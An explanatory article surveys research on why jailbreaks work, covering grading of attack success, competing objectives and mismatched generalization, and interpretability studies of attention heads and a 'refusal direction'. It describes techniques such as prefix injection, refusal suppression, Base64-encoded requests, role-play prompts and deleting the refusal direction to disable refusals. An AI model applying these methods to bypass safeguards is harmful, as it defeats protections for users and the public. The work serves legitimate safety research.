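# Mechanistic explanations of jailbreaks and whether they predict new attacks

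## What is a jailbreak, and what would count as predicting one?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model carry out a request it would refuse if asked plainly. People began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2026 developers were still inviting outsiders to report new ones.

Researchers have proposed several explanations of why jailbreaks work, some based on how developers train the models and others on measurements of what happens inside them. An explanation would be most useful to developers if it predicted attacks nobody has tried yet, but showing that it does this is much harder than showing that it fits known attacks.

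### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes every reply by repeatedly picking one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns languages, facts, programming and more obscure skills, which may include reading Morse code, since the web contains examples of it. The pretrained model only continues text, so it might follow a question with another question, as on a page of exam problems. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. They give it examples of instructions with good answers, and they reward the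 kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the resulting model as having separate objectives for language modelling, instruction following and safety, which can conflict.

Current systems still follow this outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining, then post-training meant to make the assistant follow a written set of values. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. So a model can have the ability to answer harmful requests without the habit of refusing them, and a jailbreak is one way for a user to bypass that habit in a model that has it.

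### One request in two wrappings

In a mild example from Wei and colleagues, a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and the model refuses. The user then makes the same request in a different form, and the model names the tools. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request.

Other definitions differ slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. Anthropic, in a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, counts unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous exchanges. An explanation of how a model comes to refuse won't cover an attack that only gets past a classifier, so it matters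 whether an experiment tested the model's own refusals or a classifier.

"Would refuse if asked plainly" is also imprecise, because the software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, a hundred times each with no jailbreak. For half of the requests, a fairly strict grader counted at least one response as a success. It is therefore more accurate to say that a jailbreak lowers the probability of refusal.

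### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the stop-sign example only types text and reads the replies, which security researchers call black-box access. NIST distinguishes this from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and places gray-box attacks in between. An attacker who has the weights can compute how each small change to a prompt would shift the output, and use that to search for an attack automatically. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, but that isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here because it changes the model rather than the input.

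White-box work matters even for models whose weights are secret, because an attack developed on one model sometimes transfers to another. An attacker can prepare a prompt on a freely downloadable model and then try it on a commercial one. But outside researchers can look for the internal causes of a jailbreak only in models whose weights they have, and those causes may not operate in a closed commercial model.

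### Looking inside the model

A modern language model is a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates that list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Early activations mostly reflect the word itself, while later ones reflect its context, so "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "loan". The last token's activation after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

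Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes in information from those with the most weight. One head might carry information from the harmful noun in a request to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. If a jailbreak disrupted that head, the model could start its reply without the information it needed to refuse. This example is hypothetical, but researchers can test such claims by switching off a head and observing what changes.

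An activation with four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. If *v* is the resulting arrow, scaled to length one, and *x* is an activation, then the dot product *v·x* measures how strongly the direction is present in *x*. Researchers can delete the direction by replacing *x* with *x* − (*v·x*)*v*, or strengthen it by adding a positive multiple of *v*. If either change alters the model's behaviour, the direction has a causal role in that behaviour.

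A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether an attack is likely to succeed. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but a good probe shows only that the activation contains the information, which may have no effect on what the model does. Much of the disagreement over internal explanations is about whether researchers have shown that a property affects the model's behavior or only that a probe can detect it.

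### Scoring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. Researchers have never agreed on what counts as fulfilling a request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found at least three thresholds in use: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt, or its response achieves the harmful aim. They say this is one reason they could not always reproduce published rates.

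The simplest grader looks for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none of them appears in the response. This can greatly overstate how often an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, those with little text in a model's training data, and tried them on three small models. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model grading the same attack for specific and convincing content gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

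Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a stricter grader to deal with such cases. It scores a response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that is willing but empty. Against human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new grader was off by about 0.01.

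Besides sloppy grading, jailbreak success is overstated because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any drop in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. They also wrapped harmless exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in safety-trained models tended to make the answers worse, so a grader that checks only for willingness often gives its highest scores to the jailbreaks that produce the worst answers.

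Even better graders make mistakes, and repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. The same formula applies to a grader's errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common graders with human labels, and on one dataset the best of them wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. If such errors were independent, an attack that never worked but had 25 tries at each request would appear to succeed on about 78% of requests. Real errors probably cluster on certain responses, which would lower that figure, but the inflation is still large enough to make an attack that never works look effective.

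Weak graders can also undercount compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 responses, and the share each labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The low figures came from small language models, which tended to label harmful answers as "evasive" when they were framed as fiction or history.

The MLCommons benchmark is a recent and careful effort, but its automated grader still makes many errors. On a set of responses that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violations and missed 16.4% of the real violations. Those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the measured rate of unsafe responses would then be at least 37.9%, and under attack it was 18.65%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to grade than the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as precise. They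 also report that 11.08% of responses were unsafe without any attack, so an attack's raw success rate includes some unsafe answers the model would have given anyway.

This limits what anyone can conclude from comparing two published rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison is sound if both rates estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. Comparing a rate from single attempts scored by phrase matching with a rate from the best of fifty attempts scored by a rubric doesn't meet that standard.

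### Three kinds of account

A training-level explanation attributes jailbreaks to what developers trained the model on and what they trained it to do. The two best-known examples come from Wei and colleagues. In competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse. In mismatched generalization, the model is able to handle inputs that its safety training did not cover. Such an explanation applies to any model with a similar training history, and using it doesn't require the model's weights.

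An internal explanation describes a jailbreak in terms of the model's activations and components. One possible explanation is that a jailbreak succeeds by weakening a refusal direction, whose strength causally affects whether the model refuses. Such claims are more exact and easier to refute than explanations based on training, but they initially apply to only one model. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same attack, because training produced the internal mechanisms.

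Some findings are empirical regularities, patterns that support extrapolation without explaining why they hold. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 models and found that a jailbreak transfers more reliably from one model to another when it works strongly on the first and when the two models represent ordinary prompts in similar ways. The paper offers a hypothesis about the cause but states that the specific mechanism is unknown. An empirical regularity like this may predict better than either kind of explanation as long as conditions stay the same.

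### Four tests of prediction

The easiest test of any of these accounts is whether it can describe each known jailbreak. A good fit is weak evidence for the account, because its authors had usually seen those jailbreaks before they wrote it.

Predicting the effect of a controlled change is a harder test. Researchers state in advance what will happen if they change one thing, such as deleting a direction or adding a batch of safety training, and then run the experiment. If the model still refuses after they delete a supposed refusal direction, that is evidence against the explanation.

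An even harder test uses a held-out attack. Researchers build the explanation, probe or defence from some jailbreak families and test it on a family they kept out of the data. The test is more demanding when that family differs more from the others. A probe that learned from one kind of role play and then recognises another has generalised only a little. The researchers also already know that the held-out family exists and works.

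The hardest test is to predict a new family of jailbreaks before anyone reports it. The forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, so it must state what the inputs will have in common, which models they will work on, how many attempts are allowed, and which grader will judge success. The test also has to count wrong predictions, because a researcher who lists forty possible families and gets one right may have done no better than guessing.

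A broad explanation can fit every known attack and still be of very little help in predicting new ones. For example, one explanation is that jailbreaks put requests into forms that safety training did not cover. Every successful attack fits, because its success is the main evidence that training didn't cover it. A failed attack also fits, because training may have covered that form or the model may have been unable to read it. Almost every possible string of text is absent from the safety data, but hardly any of those strings are jailbreaks.

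In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small perturbations of the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can explain this ordering, but they could also have explained the reverse, so they don't predict it. To predict it, someone would need to know which forms a given model can read and which of them its safety training covered, and outsiders rarely have the training data to check.

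A broad explanation is still somewhat useful because it narrows the search for new attacks. A tester who looks where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training has a better starting point than one who tries strings at random. Wei and colleagues used their two principles to design new attacks as well as to classify old ones. It is hard to tell how much of their success came from the principles and how much from their skill in applying them.

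## Do conflicts and gaps in safety training explain jailbreaks?

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization as explanations for jailbreaks in July 2023, and both ideas are still commonly used. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two categories.

### Competing objectives

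A chat model's objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. To refuse, the model must then either disobey a harmless instruction or produce very unlikely text.

One example is prefix injection, in which the attacker asks the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that this works in two steps. First, the model writes the opening because the instruction is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining then favours answering over refusing, because people who have just agreed to help rarely refuse in the next sentence.

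Refusal suppression depends more on instruction following. The attacker tells the model not to use apologies, disclaimers or the usual vocabulary of refusals. A model that follows these instructions gives less probability to the words that begin a refusal, so it is more likely to begin an answer. Once it has begun, pretraining again favours finishing the answer.

If this account is right, the content of the opening or the rules should matter a great deal. A neutral opening shouldn't help the attacker much, and rules that encourage apologies shouldn't help at all.

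### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 from web text and can follow requests written in it. Safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in Base64, so a model may have learned to follow Base64 requests without learning to refuse the harmful ones.

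An encoded request works as a jailbreak only if the model understands it and the model's safety training fails to carry over to it. A model that can't decode the request is safe from the attack, but only because it can't do the task. The same reasoning applies to other encodings, low-resource languages and unusual output formats.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from spring 2023. Nineteen were attacks they built or adapted, and five were altered versions for comparison. Four were popular role-play prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. The last two were an attack through the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and a control that sent each request unchanged.

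The main test used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The companies had used such examples to inform their safety training, which made these requests a hard target. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable token every time and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear. They then tried the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 new requests written by GPT-4, selected because both models refused them when asked plainly. The researchers had not looked at these requests while designing the attacks.

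Some of the results on the 32 requests were as follows.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest combined attack | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| Best community prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Same, with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
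| No attack | 3% | 0% | 3% |

The altered versions are ablations, which remove or change one ingredient to see whether it matters. On GPT-4, both attacks became less successful when altered, as the theory predicts. Prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests, but on 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable opening. Refusal suppression's success rate fell from 25% to zero when the researchers inverted the rules.

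With only 32 requests, though, each one accounts for about three percentage points. Prefix injection had seven successes against two on GPT-4, which could easily be luck, but the result is more convincing alongside the nine against one on GPT-3.5. It never worked on Claude, so the comparison there is uninformative. The evidence for refusal suppression is stronger, with eight successes against none on GPT-4 and five against none on Claude.

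The Base64 results are the best evidence for mismatched generalization, which implies that the more capable model would be more vulnerable to this attack. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5, whose responses were unclear 91% of the time. GPT-3.5 also failed a harmless riddle in the same encoding, so it evidently couldn't read the requests.

GPT-4 refused 66% of the Base64 requests. In one case it decoded the text, restated the request and then declined it. Safety training had apparently carried over to Base64 some of the time. Wei and colleagues also say that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but on GPT-4 that claim rests on three successes for encoded requests and two for encoded replies.

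### Did the theory produce better attacks?

The combined attacks use several competing-objectives techniques along with Base64. On the first 32 requests, the largest combined attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, compared with 75% and 0% for the best community prompt. On the 317 new requests, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude, compared with 86% and 0% for the community prompt. This suggests the combined attacks had not merely been fitted to the first 32 requests, though the advantage on GPT-4 shrank from 19 points to 7.

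The comparison wasn't set up to measure whether theory produces better attacks than trial and error. The community prompts were public and popular, and both companies had been updating their models against known jailbreaks, whereas no developer had seen the new attacks. The researchers also tried nineteen attacks of their own and only four from the website, and the best of nineteen will tend to look better than the best of four even if the two groups are equally good on average.

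The best community prompt combined role play with detailed instructions and a forced opening, so Wei and colleagues count it as a competing-objectives attack too, although its writers devised it without the theory. On GPT-3.5 the ranking reversed, with the community prompt succeeding on 97% of requests and the combined attacks on 3% or fewer. The theory can explain this, since the combined attacks relied on Base64, which GPT-3.5 couldn't read well enough, but an attacker who followed the theory without knowing that would have chosen the weaker attack.

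A fair test would give two equally skilled groups the same time and the same number of attempts, and teach the theory to only one of them. Without this comparison, the experiment shows only that attacks designed with the two principles in mind worked on the best-defended models at the time.

### Why a larger model might not help

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not remove either weakness. For competing objectives they pointed to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of its chat models. In outline, training maximises

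reward − *β* × (distance from the starting model) + *γ* × (fit to pretraining text)

where *β* and *γ* are weights that the developer chooses. The distance term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Safety affects only the reward. The other two terms hold the model close to its earlier habits, so even during safety training the model is trading safety off against pretraining.

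A standard result about this kind of objective shows how the trade-off could matter. If we ignore the last term, the best possible model satisfies

odds of refusing after training = odds before training × exp(*Δ*/*β*)

where *Δ* is the extra reward for refusing rather than complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training multiplies the odds of refusal by 10,000. For a plain request the starting model might refuse with odds of 1 to 100, and training turns that into 100 to 1 in favour of refusing. After an agreeable opening the starting odds might be 1 to 1,000,000. The same multiplication then gives 1 to 100, and the model nearly always complies.

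The number of parameters doesn't appear in this calculation, which is roughly Wei and colleagues' point. But developers control two terms that do, *β* and the reward. They can reward refusal more heavily after agreeable openings, or let the model move further from its starting point. So the argument shows that a conflict exists and that scale won't remove it, but not that the conflict must be large enough for jailbreaks to succeed.

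Larger models acquire more abilities, and safety training won't necessarily generalize as widely as those abilities do. Wei and colleagues therefore expected mismatched generalization to create more ways to attack larger models, and GPT-4's ability to read Base64 had already created one.

Later measurements mostly support the claim by Wei and colleagues that scale alone does not prevent these jailbreaks. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, with templates from Wei and colleagues. Each request got up to ten tries. Success fell only from 99% on the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94% on the one with 7 billion. With adversarial suffixes, it fell much further, from 99% to 73%. All three models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for commercial systems.

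*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between a model's size and the average success of attacks on it. It suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to elaborate attacks because they understand them better. In experiments on classification tasks, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models weren't consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. Scale may well help a developer who also keeps training against attacks, and Wei and colleagues' argument doesn't rule that out.

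Further training doesn't always make a model harder to jailbreak either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an openly documented model, after successive stages of its training. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers suggest that the last stage's all-or-nothing rewards can lower the priority the model gives to refusal. If so, the conflict between objectives would arise during training, before any attacker writes a prompt.

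### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded from the two weaknesses that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request or reply written in it. Human reviewers have the same problem with disguised text. An attacker can also use a strong model to help attack that same model. One of the nineteen attacks used GPT-4 to find the sensitive words in a request and then disguised them. It succeeded on 59% of requests to Claude.

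Parity is a sensible condition but hard to verify. A developer would need to know everything a model can read and do, and models sometimes develop abilities that no one planned. Parity also would not resolve the conflict between objectives, since a model can understand a harmful request and still comply.

Wei and colleagues suggested that solving that problem might require developers to build in human values from pretraining onwards. Some developers have since taken the related approach of filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes safety fine-tuning as often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact, and reports that this view has encouraged the filtering. A jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that a model never acquired, but the survey notes that a filtered model may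 still find the material through tools such as online search.

### Do the categories explain too much?

Researchers' use of the two categories supports the complaint that almost any successful attack can be made to fit them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) places attacks that force the model's reply to open agreeably under mismatched generalization, although Wei and colleagues used prefix injection as their leading example of competing objectives. The attacks differ slightly, because in the 2025 paper the attacker writes the opening directly into the model's reply instead of asking for it, but the effect on the model is much the same.

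Researchers also disagree about how to classify adversarial suffixes. Peláez-González and colleagues put them in a third category, lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input produce large changes in behaviour. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) defines competing-objectives attacks as searches for a prompt that makes a harmful output as likely as possible, which fits fairly well with how attackers find suffixes. When researchers assign the same attack to different causes, readers can't tell from the label which cause is at work.

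A defender of the theory can reply that the causes overlap, since a forced opening may both create a conflict and put the model in a situation its safety training rarely covered. That seems right to me, but it makes the theory harder to test, so the ablations are a better defence.

The categories do rule out some results when they are paired with a controlled change. It would have counted against the theory if a neutral greeting had worked as well as an agreeable one, or if GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to requests it couldn't read.

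The theory also doesn't predict success rates. The nineteen attacks' success rates on GPT-4 ranged from 9% to 94%, and six of the attacks never worked on Claude. Someone who knew only the two principles could not have ranked the attacks by success rate. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies keep their models' details private.

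Claude's resistance to role-play prompts is the clearest example of a result the theory did not predict. Three of the four community prompts failed on every request, and the fourth succeeded on 9%, although the paper's text gives 0% for all four. These prompts create strong conflicts between objectives, and three of the four worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4.

The likely reason is that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Under two of the prompts, Claude failed to answer even the harmless riddle, which suggests that it had learned to reject the form of the prompt as well as its content. The attacks' failure fits the theory, but only in hindsight, because their success would have fitted equally well. The theory gets stronger support from the finding that at least one attack worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests. If safety training covers some forms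 of prompt and misses others, closing one route should leave others open.

### Combining attacks on a newer model

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason about safety before it answers. The three techniques were a comparison of good and bad answers presented as education, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. The comparison alone had a 14.3% success rate, and all three together had a 71.4% success rate. They take this as support for mismatched generalization because, they argue, the model had learned to resist each technique but not the combination.

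The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The rates are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, which matches the attack succeeding in one and five of the seven harm categories. Of the three ingredients, only the comparison has a published result on its own, and combining it with the self-rating worked as well as using all three.

Shida and colleagues explain the result as overload, meaning that the model's other tasks keep it from applying its safety rules. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by adding an equally demanding but irrelevant task. The labels are unclear here too, since they list educational framing as an example of competing objectives but count an attack built on it as evidence for mismatched generalization. The study does suggest that combinations can still work better than single techniques on a newer model, as they did in 2023,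 but it provides little evidence about why.

### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested the pull towards continuation more directly in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They compared complete harmful questions with versions that broke off mid-sentence, on open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. If pretraining pulls a model towards finishing an incomplete sentence, refusal should be hardest before the sentence ends.

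The unfinished versions succeeded more often than the complete questions on every model, and refusals tended to appear only after the model had completed the sentence. Newer models resisted both versions better. The effect depended heavily on the kind of cue at the break. Cues that introduced a method or a numbered step were effective, while hypothetical and corrective cues led to fewer harmful answers than the complete question did. A general tendency to continue text can't explain that difference by itself.

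Kim and colleagues then trained a Llama model to refuse immediately when it encountered some of these cues. The model became much more resistant to one kind of cue in the training data, but hardly more resistant to others. Of the kinds left out of training, it became more resistant to only one and more vulnerable to most. So a weakness that looks like a conflict between objectives also produced a failure of safety training to generalise, and the two explanations seem to describe different parts of the same problem.

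### Attention heads for continuing and for refusing

If objectives compete, the model might contain separate components that favor each one. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for such components in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small and fairly old models. They placed an agreeable opening either inside the user's message or just after the marker that ends it, where the model treats the opening as the start of its own reply. Chat services don't usually let users place text after that marker. On Llama-2, the attack never worked with the opening inside the message, but it succeeded on up to 58% of requests, depending on the test set, when the opening came after the marker.

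To find the attention heads responsible, they ran both versions, copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then switched off the most influential heads individually. They called a head a safety head if jailbreaks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if they succeeded less often.

On the test set where the jailbreak success rate was 58%, making three safety heads five times stronger cut the rate to 16%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Switching off three safety heads raised it to 75%, and switching off three continuation heads lowered it to 44%. Switching off three random heads left it at 58%.

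These results are causal, and the comparison with random heads shows that the effect is specific to the chosen heads. Some of the agreement is built in, though, because the researchers named the heads according to what happened when they switched them off. Strengthening the heads is a more independent check. Much of the jailbreak remains unexplained, since the attack still worked on 44% of requests with the three continuation heads switched off. The researchers also scored success by matching rules against only the first 32 tokens of each reply, which may overstate the success rate.

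The experiment also doesn't distinguish a conflict from a gap. If safety training never included replies that begin with agreement and then turn to refusal, the safety heads might respond weakly in that unfamiliar position. The continuation heads would then have little to counteract them, and the measurements could look the same. Deng and colleagues also didn't test whether their continuation heads drive ordinary text completion on harmless prompts, which they would need to show.

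### When the answer format leaves no room to refuse

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, came closer to separating the effects of conflicts and gaps in safety training. They used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also rewrote the questions as open ones without answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

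The researchers added the parts of the prompt separately to test whether the multiple-choice form might be unfamiliar to safety training, which would be a gap. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of starting a refusal was still about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. It fell to about 0.05 when they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, and Qwen behaved the same way.

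The options alone had little effect, and the instruction about the reply caused nearly all of the change. That resembles refusal suppression, because the model can't both obey the format and explain why it won't help. This is good evidence for competing objectives, although safety training may also have lacked examples with such strict formats. A weaker tendency to refuse is also less alarming here than for an open request, because a single letter reveals much less than a full answer.

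The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. This raised Llama's probability of starting a refusal from about 0.007 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, so the selected heads do seem to compete with refusal. But 0.05 is still far below Llama's 0.5 without the format instruction, and in Qwen refusal didn't return at all.

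## How does a model refuse, and what does a jailbreak change inside it?

Attention heads in different layers add their output to the same activations, so they can all promote refusal by pushing those activations in the same direction. Two years before Deng and colleagues identified individual safety heads, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of the 13 open-weight chat models they studied. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

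### Finding the refusal direction

Chat software places a few fixed template tokens between the user's message and the start of the reply. When the model processes these tokens it has read the whole request but hasn't written anything yet, so Arditi and colleagues took their measurements there. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every layer and every template token they computed

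*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gave them one candidate for each combination of layer and token. They tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best removed refusal when they deleted it and best caused refusal when they added it, with little other change in the model's behaviour.

As a made-up example with two numbers per activation, suppose two harmful requests give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so *r* = (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products with *v* are 6.6 and 6.2 for the harmful requests and 1.2 and 1.6 for the harmless ones, so the direction separates the two groups well.

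To delete the direction from (5, 4), we subtract 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (1.28, −0.96), a point whose dot product with *v* is zero. The activation keeps whatever it encoded at right angles to *v*, which is why a model can lose its refusals without losing its other abilities. To add the direction to the harmless activation (2, 0), we add *r* and get (5, 4), the original activation for one of the harmful requests. Real activations have thousands of numbers and wouldn't match exactly.

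### What happened when researchers removed or added it

Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every layer and every token and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The models refused far fewer of these than the unaltered models, which had refused nearly all of them, and produced unsafe answers. The researchers then added *r* at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

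These results are causal, because the researchers changed only the activations and kept the prompts the same. They chose the direction because it had these effects, but they tested it on requests they had not used to choose it. The change was also fairly specific to refusal. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The finding gave anyone with an open model's weights a way to disable its refusals with little compute.

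Deleting the direction didn't always make a model comply with harmful requests. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording didn't fully explain the difference. Some Llama-2 models can evidently still refuse without the direction, at least when a system prompt is present.

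Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it does, and they acknowledge that it might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. They also used it to study how one adversarial suffix affects a small model.

### Does it hold on newer models?

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, removed a similar direction from four newer open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They edited one layer at a time, and only at the template tokens just before the reply. At the most effective settings, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers derived the direction from the same requests. They also cite later work that found several independent refusal directions, so the original result is best read as showing that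 one direction is usually enough to control refusal, even if there are others.

Larger and more heavily trained models may be harder to steer. *Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to steer eight open models towards compliance. GPT-oss-20B gave harmful answers to as many as 94% of requests, while GPT-oss-120B gave none. GPT-oss-120B may still have a refusal direction, because the two methods disagreed sharply about some of the other models, so a failure may reflect the method.

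### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with harmless ones that they answered. A direction found this way could track whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or both. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues also included harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025).

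One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat template. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered sat near other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request sat near harmless ones that the model also answered. The difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction.

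Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model could answer with an affirmative word or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer from "No" to the affirmative, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The switch shows that the harmfulness direction doesn't merely push the model towards negative words.

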